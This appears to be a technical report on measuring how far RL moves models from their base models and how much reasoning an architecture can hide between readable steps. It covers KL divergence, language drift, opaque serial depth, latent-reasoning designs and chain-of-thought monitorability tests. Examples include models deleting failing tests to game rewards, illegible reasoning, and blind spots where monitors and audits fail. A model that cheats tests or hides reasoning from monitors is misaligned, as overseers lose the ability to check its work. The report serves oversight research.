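The KL divergence between two models depends on whose answers the average covers. Suppose a base model answers a question with "yes" half the time, and the trained model does so 90% of the time. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the divergence is

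$$KL(\text{trained} \parallel \text{base}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

Averaging over the base model's answers instead gives 0.51 nats. Published studies use both directions, so their figures aren't always comparable.

Many RL methods subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, to keep the model from straying. In the general form given by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, training maximises

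$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, KL(\pi \parallel p)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward, $p$ is a fixed reference model (usually the model as it stood before RL), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, KL(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

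The exponential makes this optimum very sensitive to $\beta$. Suppose the base model takes some action, such as deleting a failing test, once in a million attempts, and that action earns 1 more reward than any other.

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | New probability of the action | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.0724 | 1 million | 50% | 6.2 nats |
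| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

Halving the penalty turns an occasional lapse into a near-certain habit. Some popular methods set $\beta$ to zero, which removes this restraint altogether.

The formula describes an endpoint that training may not reach. RL can only reward an action that the model takes in some rollout, and a one-in-a-million action will almost never appear in 16 rollouts of one task. But a run of a million tasks with 16 rollouts each, as in the earlier example of RL compute, contains 16 million rollouts. If the action occurs at that rate in every task, it should appear about 16 times even before any reward has made it more common.

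A simpler procedure helps to interpret a KL value. Draw $n$ answers from the base model and keep the one with the highest score. The resulting distribution differs from the base model's by at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The limit is exact when no two answers tie. It is 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 12.8 for the best of a million. A trained model that differs from its base model by 3.6 nats per answer has moved about as far as it would by picking the best of 100 base-model answers. Over a 1,000-token answer, that averages 0.0036 nats per token, so a KL figure means little unless it is labelled as per answer or per token.

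### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL works like picking the best of many drafts, the base model should match the trained one when given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They compared base or instruction-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by RL on mathematics, code or visual puzzles. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then usually overtook them.

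The team also ran its own RL on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 2,000 mathematics problems and tested checkpoints during training. The table gives the results on the training problems.

| RL steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On 821 problems kept out of training, the one-attempt score rose from 10.2% to 28.3% after training, while the 256-attempt score fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. A version that another team had trained with RL solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the RL model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of these.

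Base models will get some mathematics problems right by luck, because the answer is often a small number and the models make hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Correct code is harder to produce by guessing, and the results on coding problems followed the same pattern.

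A Qwen model fine-tuned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts, which RL had not achieved. Learning from a stronger model's text can therefore move a model further from its base than RL does. This is another reason to record where synthetic data came from.

The main reply is that these runs were too short. In ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that extensive sampling from the starting model did not solve. That is a fair objection to a study that stopped at 450 steps on one kind of problem. However, ProRL's starting model had already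 been trained on R1's reasoning, so the result concerns what RL adds to a distilled model rather than to a base model.

Tasks that require many steps and tools looked like a better place to find new abilities, since web pages contain few examples of them. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 open base models of 3 to 35 billion weights with their finished versions on three such benchmarks. They gave the base models a simple prompt and a forgiving way of calling tools. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they sorted the tasks by how often the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 succeeded in 128 attempts:

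| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% | 26% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks but unable to do many that it could sometimes do before. On this benchmark, the largest Gemma base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, while the smallest had not done so after 128.

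Oh and colleagues summarise such curves in one number, the "sharpening tax". They divide each model's gain from extra attempts by the share of tasks it fails on one attempt, then subtract the finished model's result from the base model's. The tax was positive in 36 of 42 comparisons, but a positive tax doesn't always mean a loss of ability. Suppose a base model solves 70% of tasks on one attempt and 90% in two, and the finished model solves 80% and 90%. The finished model is ahead on one attempt and level on two, yet the tax on two attempts is $0.2/0.3 - 0.1/0.2 \approx 0.17$. Oh and colleagues also switched off the finished models' extended reasoning, where RL has had its most visible effect. The developers had not fully disclosed how they trained the finished models.

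By contrast, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhai et al., 2026) finds that RL on multi-step tasks can take a model beyond what its base model reaches. The dispute now seems to be about which tasks and training lengths produce new capabilities. None of these studies covers an RL run as large as those at the frontier, where the amount of training might matter most.

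Whether RL creates new behaviours or only sharpens existing ones matters less for misalignment than it seems to. If a base model deletes failing tests once in a million attempts, pass@k with a large enough $k$ would count the behaviour as present before training. If RL then raises the rate to 2%, the model has become 20,000 times as likely to cheat, although by that standard no new behaviour has appeared. The claim that RL only sharpens existing behaviours is therefore reassuring only if the base model has none that would be dangerous if they became common.

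### Staying close to the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect RL to stay near its starting point. They argue that among the ways to do a new task well, RL tends to find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, once by RL with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and once by imitating examples. They repeated both methods with dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. The RL models kept nearly all their old skills as they improved on the new task, while the models trained by imitation lost old skills as they gained new ones.

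A toy version explains the difference. A small network had to label pictures of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. A network that already tends to label a 4 as "4" can keep doing so under RL. Imitation examples might instead label every 4 as "8", which is equally correct but further from the network's existing behaviour. Across both methods, the KL divergence from the original network on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

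RL keeps a model close to its base model because the model learns from its own attempts. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong answers and trained the model only to imitate its own correct ones, the drift stayed small. When they built imitation examples to be as close as possible to the original network, a model trained on them forgot even less than one trained with RL. They did not test this at frontier scale.

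Their mathematics also gives a minimum distance. If the base model passes a task with probability $p$, the nearest model that always passes is the one that keeps the base model's successful answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence from the base model is

$$KL = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

which is 0.69 nats when the base model passes half the time and 3.9 when it passes 2% of the time. Harder tasks therefore require more drift.

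This preference for nearby solutions can favour cheating. Suppose the base model solves a coding task honestly once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 100 it cheats by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task. Of all the models that always pass the tests, the one closest to the base model keeps the same ratio of cheating to honest solutions, so it cheats 99% of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is 4.6 nats, compared with 9.2 nats for a model that always solves the task honestly. On easy tasks, where honest solutions are more common than cheating, the same preference favours honesty. A low KL divergence is therefore not evidence of safety unless the reward distinguishes honest solutions from cheating.

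### Counting the weights that changed

Another way to compare two models is to look at their weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of RL directly on a base model, 86% of the weights were unchanged. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

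Part of the effect comes from how computers store the weights. Most developers use a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight of 1.001 is rounded to 1. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL runs in a more precise format, the models were equally good but the sparsity disappeared. Zhu and colleagues designed a test suited to bfloat16 and found a wider range, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after fine-tuning. A later paper, *Sparsity Curse* (2026), also found that RL changes fewer stored weights than fine-tuning does.

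Longer RL training seems to change more of a model's weights. The study by Zhu and colleagues included five RL runs that began from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. Three runs on mathematics or code alone left 46% to 54% of the weights unchanged, while the two long ProRL runs left 38% and 36% unchanged. The ProRL runs also used more varied tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

The number of weights that changed apparently doesn't matter much for behaviour. In the digit experiment, the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how the researchers measured size. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes, though sparse, affected nearly every part of the network and were not confined to a few simple directions. The claim that RL "barely touches the model" is therefore only weakly reassuring. It describes the weights,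 and a small change in them can alter which action the model prefers.

### Strange words and illegible reasoning

Drift from human language is easiest to see in the chain of thought. RL on final answers doesn't reward readable reasoning, so a model can start to use words in its own way. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, noticed that o3's reasoning repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "watchers" in senses that were often hard to make out. GPT-5's reasoning in an evaluation by METR, a research organisation, includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions".

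*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects further cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. DeepSeek added a penalty for this, which made the text more readable but lowered the scores. Jose (2025) found that frontier reasoning models sometimes write passages that people cannot follow, and that removing those passages makes the models' answers considerably worse. This suggests that the passages are part of the reasoning, and that a reader who skips them misses some of it. Ordinary users also encounter milder drift. One online tool translates "Claudish", the habitual style of Anthropic's models, into English, so that "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge".

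Sullivan and Koller then asked when such drift occurs. They trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, separately by RL and by imitation of written solutions, with five runs of each. To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points and had three other models guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. Reasoning from the RL versions of Llama and Gemma was harder to follow than that from the imitation-trained versions, even when the two were about equally accurate. Models from different RL runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models from different imitation runs of the same base model, which suggests that each RL run had drifted in its own direction.

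Qwen showed almost no such difference. It could already solve many of the problems, while Llama and Gemma started near zero, and most of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that strange language appears when RL has to find new behaviour, not when it strengthens old behaviour. Three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence for this, but the conclusion fits the $\log(1/p)$ rule, since a task the base model almost never solves requires more drift. It also suggests that Yue and colleagues' finding that RL mostly strengthened old behaviour may not hold for the hardest tasks that frontier developers use.

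Sullivan and Koller also prove that RL on final answers sets no upper limit on drift from human language, whereas imitation of a fixed set of examples does. The reward therefore doesn't prevent drift, but the proof doesn't show how much will occur. Their stronger theorem is that limiting drift always limits the achievable reward. They measure drift as $KL(\text{human} \parallel \text{model})$, which grows without bound as the model's probability for any answer people sometimes give approaches zero. Suppose 1% of people get a sum wrong. As a model becomes more certain of the right answer, its drift from people grows without limit by this measure, even if its reasoning stays perfectly readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, so the theorem doesn't establish that readable reasoning must reduce performance, though it did in DeepSeek's case.

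### What an average can hide

A model's average divergence from its base is a poor guide to its behaviour in rare situations. Suppose that a trained model is identical to its base on all but one prompt in 10,000, and that on this prompt training has raised the probability of the action from the first example from one in a million to 99.8%. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.0014, which an auditor would probably dismiss. The risk grows if the rare situation is one where the model believes nobody is checking, especially if RL has also made it better at recognising tests. Conversely, a harmless change of format can produce a large average because it affects every answer.

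The reference point can also move. Write $h$ for the distribution of human text, $p$ for the base model and $q$ for the finished one. The distance of the finished model from human text is

$$KL(q \parallel h) = KL(q \parallel p) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{h(x)}\right]$$

Researchers can measure the first term on the right but not the second, because nobody can compute $h$. When developers pretrained mostly on human text, they could hope that the second term was small. But much of K2-Horizon's pretraining text came from models that had been through RL. Such a base model already writes somewhat like a trained reasoner, so later RL may change it very little. A low KL value would then reflect a changed baseline, not a return to imitating people. The baseline also affects what RL does. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports experiments where changing the pretraining mix changed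 which behaviours the same RL amplified.

### Measurements open to outsiders

Outsiders can measure almost none of this for the leading closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the base models behind their flagships or the KL values from training, and they usually show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. Outsiders can measure much more with open models. To estimate KL divergence, for example, a researcher has the finished model answer a set of prompts, computes the probability of every token under both the finished and base models, and averages the difference in log probabilities. This takes two downloads and modest computing power.

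| Measurement | What an outsider needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per token | Weights of both models | Situations missing from the prompts |
| Probability of one specified action | Weights of both models | Other ways of wording the same action |
| Pass@k | The ability to run both models many times | Whether the model solved the task or fooled the scorer |
| Legibility of the reasoning | The original chain of thought | Reasoning that reads well but omits steps |

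The second measurement deserves more use than it gets. An auditor would have to sample about three million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million action. An auditor with access to the weights can instead write out the action, such as a command that deletes a test file, and compute its probability with a single pass through each model. This would reveal a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before ordinary testing was likely to catch it.

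*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the legibility of a model's reasoning from 0 (gibberish or the wrong language) to 4 (easy for a user to follow). It separately scores whether the reasoning includes all the steps needed to reach the answer. Scoring successive versions of an open model would show how legibility and completeness change, which is more informative than a collection of odd phrases.

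Closed developers could publish comparable figures without releasing weights. They could run a public set of prompts through the base and finished models and report the largest divergences as well as the average. They would also have to say which model served as the reference, because a developer that measured from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on model-written reasoning could truthfully report that RL had changed very little.

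## Measuring how much an architecture can compute between readable steps

Researchers can compare a finished model with its base model only after both have been trained. A developer chooses the architecture before training, and it limits how much reasoning the model can do without writing anything down. The architecture is therefore early evidence of what a model could hide, but it doesn't show whether the model hides anything.

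### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Some calculations split easily into parts that can be done at the same time. To add 1,000 numbers, a machine can add them in pairs, then add the 500 results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Other calculations have to be done one step at a time. An example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number, and repeating this 1,000 times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, and for a well-chosen divisor nobody knows a shortcut.

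A transformer handles the first kind of calculation well but can do only a little of the second in one pass. Even if each layer could do one squaring, a 60-layer model could do only 60 squarings per pass. It would then have to write down its result so that the written tokens could pass through the layers again. To finish, it would have to write at least 16 intermediate results.

The model also keeps a cache of what its layers computed for earlier tokens, but this doesn't remove the limit. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cached result can be read only by layers above the one that produced it. Layer 41 can use what layer 40 computed for the previous token, but layer 1 can't. Only the written token returns to the bottom layer. A token from a vocabulary of 262,144 holds at most 18 bits, while the internal state of a model 8,192 numbers wide takes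 up more than 130,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Korbak and colleagues' claim that hard tasks force a model to reason in text depends on this bottleneck.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They used circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation, instead of counting layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer.

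The method breaks a network's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as one addition or one multiplication. The user then marks the points where a person could read the content, which in an ordinary model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between marked points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. The size limit rules out a table of answers to every possible input, which would be shallow but far too large. Researchers usually can't find the shallowest circuit, so they measure the longest chain in a circuit they can construct, which gives an upper limit.

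A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The first layer takes two steps because each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function. The second layer takes four steps, one to multiply, two to add four numbers in pairs, and one to apply the function. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. In general, adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up.

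For Google's open Gemma 3 models, this method gives depths from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The team's automatic calculator gives results about 28% higher, but it runs in seconds and needs only the model's design.

### Redwood's test for a readable step

The result depends heavily on which points the user marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest ways to decide but leave the choice to the user. In September 2026, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposed a fixed test with three conditions:

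- Pretraining taught the model to produce material that people can understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- The model outputs only tokens whose meaning comes from that training, apart from a few markers such as "end of text".
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its own internal state.

These conditions also rule out training that treats a token as an adjustable quantity and tunes it to be more useful to later steps. They allow ordinary RL, fine-tuning, and learning from another model's answers.

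For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and context length $S$, Redwood gives the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number. The terms come mostly from the sums each layer has to compute. Three of these run over the model's width and one over the tokens in the context. One runs over an attention head, which typically has 128 numbers and adds 7. The last runs over an inner part of the layer that is four times as wide as the rest, which adds $\log_2 d + 2$. Smaller operations add about 8.

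A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$$

Doubling the width adds only 240, and doubling the context adds 60. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 that Redwood gets by going through the operations one at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model. Redwood's figure is lower because it lets each operation do more work, so a reported depth is hard to interpret unless the method is named.

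Looping the whole 60-layer network twice doubles its depth to 10,320. If the model instead passes its internal state back to the start for 1,000 latent steps, its depth is 5.16 million. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The example model would pass 17,000 after four latent steps. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

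Ordinary growth in model size changes depth slowly. Among open models, depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers divide it in the usual way between larger models and more data, depth grows by a factor of

$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

each year. It would then double about every three and a half years. Looping a network twice gives the same increase at once, and 1,000 latent steps match about 34 years of growth.

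### Returning the internal state to the model

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, lets a model reason without writing a token at each step. The top layer's state after each pass becomes the next input, and after a set number of these latent steps the model starts writing again. Training began with written reasoning and gradually replaced it with latent steps. GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, solved 34% of school mathematics problems with latent steps and 43% with written reasoning. On logic puzzles that required searching ahead, its accuracy was 97% with latent steps and 78% with written reasoning.

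In abstract chain of thought, which Ramji and colleagues proposed in 2026, the model still writes tokens, but from a new vocabulary with no meaning in any human language. If the vocabulary had 64 tokens, each would carry only six bits, far less than Coconut's internal state. Redwood still counts every step as opaque, because nobody taught the model to use those tokens as people would. It also suspects that designs like Coconut would start to outperform written reasoning at a smaller training scale than abstract tokens would.

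At each step, the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues combines the token it has just written with the top layer's state from the previous token, and uses the result as its next input. A model needs special training to do this because it has never had such states as input. Training on the states one token at a time would be very slow, so the team runs the whole text through the network, shifts the resulting states one place to the right, and runs the text through again with those states added. With only two passes, the model was unstable over long stretches, but using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this.

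Wang and colleagues say that their design adds no serial depth during writing, because an ordinary model's longest chain of operations also grows with the number of tokens. That is correct for total depth, but an ordinary model's chain passes through a readable token at every step, while their design has a second chain that bypasses the tokens. In the 60-layer example, a hidden chain of 5.16 million operations could accompany 1,000 tokens of normal-looking text. The team also found that its models often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the internal state.

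Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. These models matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea by letting every part of the network read the deeper layers' results for the previous token. This design did better than the full-bandwidth design at all three sizes tested. At the largest, 4 billion weights, its average accuracy on 17 benchmarks was 47.0%, compared with 45.1% for a standard model.

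These gains look smaller once the extra training passes are included. With 75% of batches run once, 22% twice and 3% three times, the full-bandwidth model needs

$$0.75 + 0.22 \times 2 + 0.03 \times 3 = 1.28$$

times as many passes as a standard model, so a 1.5-fold saving in text is worth about 17% in training compute. Xiong and colleagues use two passes for the last quarter of training, or 1.25 times as many in all. One of their smaller models matched a standard model trained on 1.38 times as much text, a net gain of about 10%. The design is still attractive to a company with many users, because it makes writing each token only about 1% more expensive. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) notes that reading a prompt also requires extra passes.

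Developers may be able to add this kind of feedback to an existing model instead of pretraining a new one. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) describes a version that takes a few billion tokens of further training. In such a model, unlike in an ordinary transformer, even meaningless filler tokens add serial computation, so the model could do a long calculation while writing only a row of dots.

### Looped transformers

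Huginn is a looped research model with 3.5 billion weights. During training, it repeated its central layers a random number of times, from 1 to 64. According to The Decoder's *Huginn*, it outperformed several open models twice its size on mathematics.

Comparing models that use the same amount of computation separates the effect of looping from that of extra computation. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German team that let each layer of a 12-layer model repeat up to three times. The looped model's mathematics score was 6.4% higher than that of a 36-layer model using the same amount of computation. Both models apply at most 36 layers per token, so the looped one did better without greater depth. Looping barely helped with everyday knowledge, which a model must store in its weights.

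Looping reached a flagship product in November 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), reports that the company adapted its pretrained GLM-5 to run 28 of its layers twice. Z.ai says that looped models trained from scratch had lagged behind standard ones at equal compute. In a controlled comparison at 30 billion weights, it found that adapting a pretrained model brought a clear gain for about 10% more training compute. It also claims that GLM-5.4 rivals models with 2 to 3 trillion weights, but at release there were no independent results or public weights to test.

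The depth of GLM-5.4 is still easy to estimate from GLM-5.2, a model in the same family, which SemiAnalysis lists as having 78 layers and a width of 6,144. With a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 86 to the depth, as in the earlier example, for a total of 6,708. Repeating 28 layers would raise this by 36% to about 9,100, which is well within the range of existing open models.

Repeating layers in a finished model seems to help only if the model is trained further. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* reports that repeating the middle layers of two finished Qwen models, with 27 billion and 125 billion weights, brought no improvement without further training.

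Some looped designs can become much deeper than the number of loops suggests. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post, describes how this could happen with a memory-saving method from the Huginn paper. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but has room to cache only five loops. The result of the sixth loop then overwrites that of the first. When the next token goes through its first loop, it reads what the previous token reached in its sixth. Each new token can therefore add five loops to a chain of hidden computation, which could reach about 5,000 loops over 1,000 tokens.

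### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model starts with a page of blanks and fills in or revises many positions at once, over a series of passes. In LLaDA and Dream, two research models, only the partly finished page carries over from one pass to the next. Redwood's test counts each of these pages as readable, so the opaque depth is the depth of a single pass. LLaDA's developers reported in 2025 that their 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 of the same size.

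Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also carries internal numbers from pass to pass alongside the text, so its opaque depth grows with every pass. A team at the company argues that it can often interpret those numbers. Redwood doubts that such interpretation could fully replace a readable chain of thought and expects it to work less well on larger models.

Even the token-only kind may be harder to follow than its depth suggests. A model that changes thousands of words at once leaves intermediate pages that look garbled. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that a chain of thought often explains the reasoning because it resembles how people write out their working, which may not be true of a series of half-filled pages.

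| Design | Opaque depth in the 60-layer example | Size of the model compared | Result against standard models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 5.16 million after 1,000 latent steps | 124 million weights | Worse at mathematics, better at some logic puzzles |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 5.16 million after 1,000 tokens | 1 billion weights | Better for the same amount of text |
| Attention latent feedback | At least 5.16 million after 1,000 tokens | 4 billion weights | Better for the same amount of text |
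| Looped transformer | 10,320 with two loops | 30 billion weights | Better, according to Z.ai |
| Text diffusion, tokens only | 5,160 | 8 billion weights | About equal |

In these comparisons, the designs that would add the most depth beat standard models only at small sizes. Looping has worked at a much larger scale, if Z.ai's comparison is sound, but two loops add only modest depth. No public result has established a large gain from hidden reasoning at frontier scale, though closed developers may have unpublished results.

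### Where the count misleads

A model can have low opaque serial depth and still be hard to monitor, because the metric doesn't measure how RL changes the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning turned into the kind of private jargon that appeared in o3, the depth would stay the same, because the model originally learned those tokens from human writing. Redwood defined the metric this way so that a developer could calculate it before training. It considered requiring the reasoning to stay legible, but feared that developers would then train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it less honest.

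The count can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, and each one twice performs a long series of rescaling steps that adds 100 to the depth. Together these add

$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

although each series works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't carry out any dangerous reasoning. Without these steps, Redwood says, the deepest remaining path is 25% shorter.

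Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a less clear case. It replaces some of the usual attention with a running memory that it updates at every token, which increases its depth. Redwood considers this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than reaching the same depth by stacking more layers. Such cases may become common. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a new model that uses both Kimi's running memory and DeepSeek's design for connecting layers.

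Measuring only the longest chain of computation between readable steps can also miss the effect of communication between agents. Suppose 1,000 deeply recurrent agents working in parallel switch from exchanging text to exchanging internal states. The longest chain might hardly change, but the agents would now form one hidden system doing 1,000 times as much computation as a single agent. Redwood suggests also tracking the largest amount of computation that any group of models can do without readable text between them.

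The measure mostly excludes what happens during training. A shallow model trained on a deep model's text could learn skills it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary sentences. Its count would still be low, so Redwood wants developers to disclose this kind of training. The measure also excludes weight updates between tasks, but it includes test-time training, which changes the weights during a task.

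### Architectural shifts that the UK AI Security Institute expects

In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a wider analysis of how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. They identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and conclude that it probably will get worse unless someone intervenes. They think readable reasoning is one of the properties developers could lose.

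Memory also affects how much a system can compute between readable steps. Today's systems mostly store memories and send messages to each other as text, which an auditor can read. The Institute's team warns that future systems might use lists of numbers instead, or keep changing their weights between sessions. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, unreadable memory removes any fixed limit on opaque depth, because each task can continue a calculation that an earlier one stored. Even a model with a shallow network could then build up a very long chain of hidden reasoning over many conversations.

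Taylor notes in a post about the analysis that the experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over. The interviews took place before Z.ai released GLM-5.4 and before the full-bandwidth results appeared. Those developments make further looping more likely, but they don't show that developers will give up written reasoning. GLM-5.4 still writes out its reasoning, and Z.ai says it sometimes goes on for too long.

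Methods for reading a model's internal numbers are a possible fallback, but the Institute's team considers the more advanced ones too immature for most safety-critical uses. The team recommends that developers track and report changes that affect oversight. Opaque serial depth is useful for this because a developer can calculate it before starting a training run, and Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests using it as the baseline.

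## Tests of what a model's written reasoning reveals

Opaque serial depth limits how much a model could work out between readable steps. Researchers can test a finished model to learn how much it actually works out without writing it down, and how much an observer can learn from what it writes. In one kind of test, they forbid written reasoning and check which tasks the model can still do. In another, they allow written reasoning and check whether a second model can use it to tell what the first one did.

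### Tasks a model can do without writing anything

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. The researchers used prompts and output limits to make each model answer without reasoning first. They rated each question by how long a person would need to answer it with pencil, paper and a calculator. They used measured times for some benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.7's estimates for many others.

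They then fitted a curve to each model's results. It can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^a}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a question that takes a person time $t$, and $a$ controls how quickly success falls as questions get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is called the 50% time horizon. GPT-5.5's was about three minutes. If $a$ were 0.5, the model would answer 71% of 30-second questions and 29% of 18-minute ones.

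The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models may reason in text. Ward and colleagues explain that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning. That was good for oversight because people could read the extra reasoning.

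Three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. Ward and colleagues doubt that it is enough to form a long-term plan to gain power. They extrapolate that the time will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 by 2030. They treat their figures as lower bounds, because reasoning models aren't used to answering immediately and might do better with other prompts. But some of the benchmarks test recall, so part of the score reflects memory. The test also measures only what a model could do without writing out its reasoning, and some models write out reasoning they don't need.

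### OpenAI's monitorability metric

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed the test that OpenAI now uses. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR (true positive rate) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and TNR (true negative rate) is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

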